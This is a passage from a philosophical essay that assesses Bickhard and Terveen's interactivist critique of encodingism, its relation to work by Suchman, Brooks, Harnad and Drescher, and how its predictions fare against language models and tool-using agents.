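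The computer scientist Diane Litman had moved some way towards this view in the 1980s with a system for following the plans behind a conversation. In one dialogue she studied with James Allen, a passenger at a railway information desk asks about a train to Montreal, the clerk gives the gate number, and the passenger asks where it is. To answer, the clerk has to see that "it" is the gate and that the passenger wants to get there to catch the train. Litman's system tracks the passenger's plan to catch a train. It also has plans for the conversation itself, such as asking for clarification or correcting a mistake, and these operate on other plans. An utterance therefore matters for its effect on a joint undertaking, as Bickhard and Terveen think it should.

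But in Litman's system the undertaking is a structure of symbols, assembled from a library of plans that a designer wrote. Whatever one thinks about content, this limits the system in practice. If the library includes plans for catching and meeting trains, the system can recognise a passenger who wants to do either, but not one who is asking the way to the gate because there is a café next to it.

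The anthropologist Lucy Suchman found a similar problem at Xerox, where she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had written a plan for each kind of copying job. The machine used the few things it could detect, such as a pressed button or a closed cover, to work out which step the users had reached, and then displayed the next instruction. It could not hear them discussing what the instructions meant. Sometimes it repeated an instruction because the users had finished one page and should copy another. They could easily think this meant they had done the step wrongly, because people often repeat a request for that reason.

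Suchman concluded in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans do not determine what people do, but are resources they use and reinterpret as they go along. Clancey draws the more general lesson that people can coordinate their activities without first having a theory of how they do it, and that they need this ability to agree on plans.

Suchman's evidence does not depend on the incoherence argument, because her transcripts show that the users and the machine were responding to different situations. It is weaker evidence for Bickhard and Terveen's own account of language, because a machine with a microphone and a larger set of plans would have avoided some of the misunderstandings, and the study cannot show how many would have remained.

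### Brooks, Harnad and Drescher

A few researchers had already rejected much of what Bickhard and Terveen criticise. Rodney Brooks at MIT built mobile robots out of layers, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer might keep the robot from hitting things while another made it wander. The robots had no central model of the room and no separate planner. This fits well with Bickhard's view that representation, action and motivation are aspects of one organisation, and that a design that separates them into modules probably rests on encodingism.

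Bickhard and Terveen think Brooks rejected too much. They argue that his robots have a primitive kind of representation, though he denies it. For example, a robot that turns until its path is clear has an internal condition that its turning may fail to satisfy, and on the interactive account this could be the beginning of content. But Brooks's denial was narrower than the title of his best-known paper, "Intelligence without Representation", suggests. A later historical study with the same main title quotes him rejecting AI's traditional schemes of representation and explicit representations of goals, but then adding: "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world." Interactivism also allows a system to pursue goals without representing them, so the two sides agree on that point.

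Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and differ from it in lacking central control. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon had gone further and called the robots orthodox symbol systems. Clancey replies that a term broad enough to cover these robots, vending machines and cats explains very little. Bickhard and Terveen's minimal notion of representation may also be too broad to explain much, though it at least excludes systems that cannot register a failure. Clancey thinks the robots' main limitation is that their designers wired in a fixed repertoire of movements, so they cannot learn new ones as people do.

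Stevan Harnad started from the problem of how symbols get their meaning. He compared a symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. He proposed grounding the basic symbols in a learned ability to sort sensory input, perhaps with a neural network. For instance, an animal that eats mushrooms has to tell them from toadstools. It gets sick when it chooses badly and gradually learns which visible features matter. The name "mushroom" can then attach to the category it has learned.

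Bickhard says that Harnad's criticism resembles his own but that Harnad seems to apply it only to symbols. On this view, a category in a network is also just a correspondence, so it needs grounding as much as the symbol does. That reply depends on the incoherence argument, as did the criticism of connectionism in general. But the mushroom example suits interactivism rather well, because the animal learns from the bad result of eating something. Harnad uses the sickness to train the sorting, whereas for Bickhard and Terveen the content would lie in the indication that eating the mushroom will turn out well.

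The work closest to the book's own view is Gary Drescher's. He turned Piaget's account of infancy into a program, which he described in *Made-Up Minds* (1991). The program controlled a hand and an eye in a small simulated world and learned schemas, each linking a context and an action to an expected result. For example, when the hand is in a certain place, closing it should lead to the feeling of an object. When a schema works only sometimes, the program can create a new item that stands for the unknown condition that makes it succeed, here the presence of an object in that place. It can learn to treat the condition as still holding when the object is out of sight.

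Drescher's program adds to its own vocabulary, which Bickhard and Terveen say Soar cannot do. It does this by acting and detecting when its expectations fail. Bickhard calls the model "a momentous advance" over standard approaches. His remaining complaint is that Drescher still takes an item to represent a condition because it corresponds to that condition. Drescher sees that failed actions are necessary for learning, but not that the possibility of such failure gives a representation its content.

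This is a real philosophical difference, but it is hard to see what Bickhard would change in the program. It creates each new item from the success or failure of a schema, without a prior description of the condition behind that result. This is very close to implicit definition. The schemas already indicate what an action will lead to, and the program can detect that they are wrong.

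## How the book was received and how its predictions have fared

### A review and some later uses

Valerie Shalin's five-page *Book Review* of Bickhard and Terveen appeared in *Minds and Machines* in 2000. She draws on both AI and the philosophy of content, citing Newell on problem spaces, Lenat and Guha on Cyc, and an article by Mark Rowlands on teleological semantics, the family of theories that includes Millikan's.

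In his 2007 paper on Brooks, Müller cites the book and two of Bickhard's articles for their critique of encodingism. He understands the critique as the question of who inside the mind could be reading the code, and calls it "a serious challenge". He thinks attempts to explain representation through natural functions, without encodings, have failed. The only alternative he sees is to stop treating mental representations as causes, and he suggests that AI might flourish if it gave up the picture of a central agent handling representations. Interactivism keeps representation and explains it by function, but Müller doesn't say whether he counts it among the failed attempts.

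Bickhard cited the book in a dispute about neuroscience. Romain Brette had criticised the field's coding metaphor, and Mirski and Bickhard (2019) replied in *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor* that the same assumption damages any model of cognition that adopts it. They also developed Brette's alternative, which starts from action. The book is one of eleven works by Bickhard in their references.

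Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, apply Bickhard's ideas to a debate about consciousness. They argue that computation is a description an observer applies to a physical process, so running the right program cannot by itself make anything conscious. In their view, consciousness depends on metabolism, the chemical activity by which an organism keeps rebuilding itself. They use Bickhard to explain why this activity gives an organism its own standards, by which a representation is correct if acting on it helps keep the organism alive and incorrect otherwise.

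For this they cite a 2009 work by Bickhard rather than the book, and their version is cruder than the book's. In the book, an indication is true if the interaction has the indicated outcome, whether or not that outcome benefits the organism. An animal that expects a berry to taste sweet is right if it does, even if the berry poisons the animal.

These writers use the general critique and leave aside the book's long studies of Soar, Cyc and other systems. The critique has also circulated widely in Bickhard's other publications. His *Vita* (2016) lists special issues on interactivism in the journals *Synthese* and *Axiomathes*, and a 2013 article that became one of the most cited in *Cognitive Development*. Much of his later work is about child development, persons and the metaphysics of processes, and he published *The Whole Person* in 2025. Terveen moved to the University of Minnesota, where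 he has worked on recommender systems and online communities.

### Language, learning and new representations

Bickhard and Terveen wrote that language understanding "will remain beyond reach" as long as researchers model utterances as encodings. They also expected encodingism to lead to a practical impasse in learning, and said no program generated its own representations of a problem.

These judgements have held up fairly well for hand-written systems. Cyc, for example, never became able to educate itself by reading. The judgements have held up less well for language models, which answer questions, translate and follow instructions in sentences that nobody has written before.

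The prediction about language is conditional, so its defenders could say that language models don't treat utterances as encodings. Such a model learns how each stretch of text changes what is likely to come next, without being given a table that pairs sentences with thoughts. It will continue "I'll drive" differently after a party than at a golf lesson. This is closer to the book's view, that an utterance operates on a shared situation, than to decoding a message.

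But Bickhard and Terveen can't easily use this defence, because they also accused connectionists of encodingism. If that criticism applied to NETtalk, which only learned to pronounce words, it is hard to see why it wouldn't apply to language models, which are much larger networks trained to predict words. If it does, their prediction applies to language models too.

The claim about learning has a similar problem. The book was right that a learner needs some way to be wrong and that NETtalk depended on people who already knew the answers, but it was wrong to expect this to hold research back for long. Elman's method of learning by predicting the next word later worked on a vast scale, and researchers could use it without first solving the problem of content.

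The claim about problem representations was open to question even in 1995. BACON, an older program that Shalin's review cites, searched experimental results for regularities. When the measured quantities weren't enough to state a law, it could introduce new ones, such as atomic weights. Bickhard and Terveen could have replied that BACON only combined what its programmers had given it, since they had supplied the means of defining these quantities.

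Language models make that reply harder to defend. If someone describes the damaged chessboard to a model only by rows and columns, as a programmer might have described it to Soar, the model can bring in the colours unprompted. This proves little by itself, because many of the texts such models learn from contain the puzzle and its solution. But AI systems have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they can't have read those proofs anywhere. This doesn't refute the book's claim outright, because not every new proof needs a new way of describing its problem. The systems may also only be combining concepts that mathematicians already had, but most human proofs do that too.

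### What the failed predictions count against

Bickhard and Terveen expected machines to fail at language and learning because the machines' states had no content for the machines themselves. If machines succeed at these tasks, then either their states do have such content or the tasks don't require it, and either way part of the book's argument is wrong.

A defender of the book would stop linking a system's performance to whether its states have content. Bickhard and Terveen allowed from the start that encodings could be useful to the people who interpret them. A pocket calculator gives correct sums although none of its states represents a number for the calculator, and a language model might be a much larger calculator. Müller allowed for this possibility in 2007. He thought that neither traditional AI nor Brooks's robots represented anything, but added that structures which people interpret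 as models and plans could still "actually" work.

This does protect the incoherence argument, since successful models count little against it if failed ones counted little for it. But the defence doesn't save the predictions. If "understanding" means having content, no performance could have shown that understanding was within reach, so the prediction gave AI researchers no information about what their programs would be able to do. The predicted *practical* impasse in learning can't be read as a claim about content.

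The defence is also somewhat awkward because Bickhard and Terveen complain in the book's first chapter that encodingists protect their assumption by blaming every failure on the particular model. An interactivist who dismisses every success as not the real thing is also protecting an assumption.

Bickhard's argument against Millikan also creates a difficulty for his own view. He argued that content which consists in history has no effects, because his two lions, identical molecule for molecule, behave identically. But if a machine without content can prove new theorems, then content seems to have no effect in mathematics, where one would have expected to need it most. The parallel is imperfect because a person and a language model, unlike the lions, may arrive at a proof by quite different means. Content might produce the proof in the person while something else produces it in the model.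 Interactivists would then have to explain what content makes possible that the substitute doesn't, and the book's answers to that question were language and learning.

### Are a language model's states about anything?

Language models might instead have content. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how they could. The title adapts Harnad's question about how symbols get their meaning. Language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers that training shapes without anyone assigning them an interpretation.

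*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists the five kinds of grounding they distinguish: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They care most about referential grounding, the connection between a state and the thing in the world it is about. They argue that some models trained only on text can have it through their history and causal relations to the world.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the role of human feedback in this argument. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on people's judgements of its answers. If the judges prefer answers that correctly name Australia's capital, training will strengthen whatever states lead the model to write "Canberra". The fact that Canberra is the capital then explains why the model has those states, even though the model has had no direct contact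 with Australia. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model can achieve this in limited domains without such feedback.

This is much like Dretske's answer about the frog, with training in place of evolution, and Bickhard would presumably give the same reply. The judges know about Canberra, and a philosopher can trace how their knowledge shaped the model, but the model can't consult its training history to find out what its states are about. The success of language models doesn't settle the old disagreement about whether it needs such access.

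Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* therefore raises the question of what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least explain how a model's answer can be false and not merely unwelcome to the reader, which matters to Bickhard and Terveen, but it would not explain how the model could discover that its answer is false.

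Harnad also discusses these systems in *Language writ large* (2025). His old example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary applies almost literally to a model trained only on text, though one wouldn't have guessed from it how much such a learner could come to do.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* gives most weight to the connection between referential grounding and relational grounding, which depends on how a model's states relate to one another. That connection also matters for interactivism, which has little except structure to explain how people can think about a town they have only read about. A model trained on text is in the same position with every town. If structure can give people's thoughts content where they lack direct contact, an interactivist can't deny content to the model just because it has only structure. There might still be a difference, because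 the reader could visit the town and find that it isn't what they expected.

### Agents that act and get results

A system that only predicts text is passive, and the book's conditions for representation concern action. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with an example from Mariel Goddu and colleagues. A system that has learned the sequence of traffic lights can predict the next colour. When the light breaks, the system has no other knowledge to use, whereas someone who can act might stop the traffic or look for the fault. The example fits a model trained on video better than one trained on text, since the text will include plenty of advice about broken traffic lights, although learning from that advice is still different from trying it.

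Many language models can now take an action and respond to the result. Suppose one is repairing a computer program and runs a test, which fails. The model rewrites a function, and its choice of that change implies that the test will now pass. If the test fails again, the implication was false, and the model tries another change without anyone outside having to notice the mistake. The test plays the role of the robot's light push, and the rewriting that of the strategies for crossing the room. The book predates such agents, so this is an inference, but by its minimal standard the model seems to have an indication that can be wrong and to be able to detect and act on the error.

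Such agents also partly address the concern raised in the book about learning what nobody yet knows. For example, Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, can reject a bad proof without having a good one to compare it with. For an agent that uses Lean while it works, a rejection is more like a baby's hunger than NETtalk's list of correct pronunciations, because the agent still has to find out what would help.

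Someone still has to choose a passing test or an accepted proof as the goal. Rafiee and Sutton distinguish this choice from the ability to detect mistakes, asking both whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards it uses are its own. A controller can measure its distance from a target, but a designer chose the target. In reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped to found, an agent can also evaluate an action by its delayed effects, but a designer still defines the reward. Rafiee and Sutton don't cite Bickhard, but they reach a very similar concern from the enactive tradition in cognitive science, which holds that perceiving is a form of skilled action.

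They also say that language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without external signals. That is true of the agent repairing a program, which needs the test result. But the robot also needs the box to stop it, and an animal needs the berry to taste bad, because anything that discovers it was wrong about the world needs feedback from the world. The origin of the standard for judging error is a more serious problem than the need for feedback.

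In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set three conditions for being an agent. A system must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, have norms, and be a source of its interactions rather than just respond to what happens. A program that works on a repair for hours seems closer to meeting the third condition than a chatbot that waits for questions. But it is no closer to having norms of its own, because the repair matters to the person who asked for it, not to the program.

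Some researchers have tried to give agents internal standards by rewarding them for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, so that they explore without being told what to look for. Rafiee and Sutton think this helps but doesn't yet produce standards that arise from the agent's own organisation. A critic might object that babies don't choose to feel hunger either. Bishop and Nasuto reply, in effect, that hunger matters to a baby because its body must keep rebuilding itself, and that a program has nothing comparable at stake.

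It isn't obvious what would count as comparable. Rafiee and Sutton wonder whether self-maintenance in a machine would concern its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned. Many robot vacuum cleaners already help keep themselves running by returning to their docks when the battery runs low. If that is enough, engineers could easily build a stake into a machine, including a language model's robot body. If metabolism is required, as Bishop and Nasuto's argument implies, then no ordinary computer could have standards of its own, and Bickhard was wrong to say that the organisation needed for representation is, in principle, easy to design and build.
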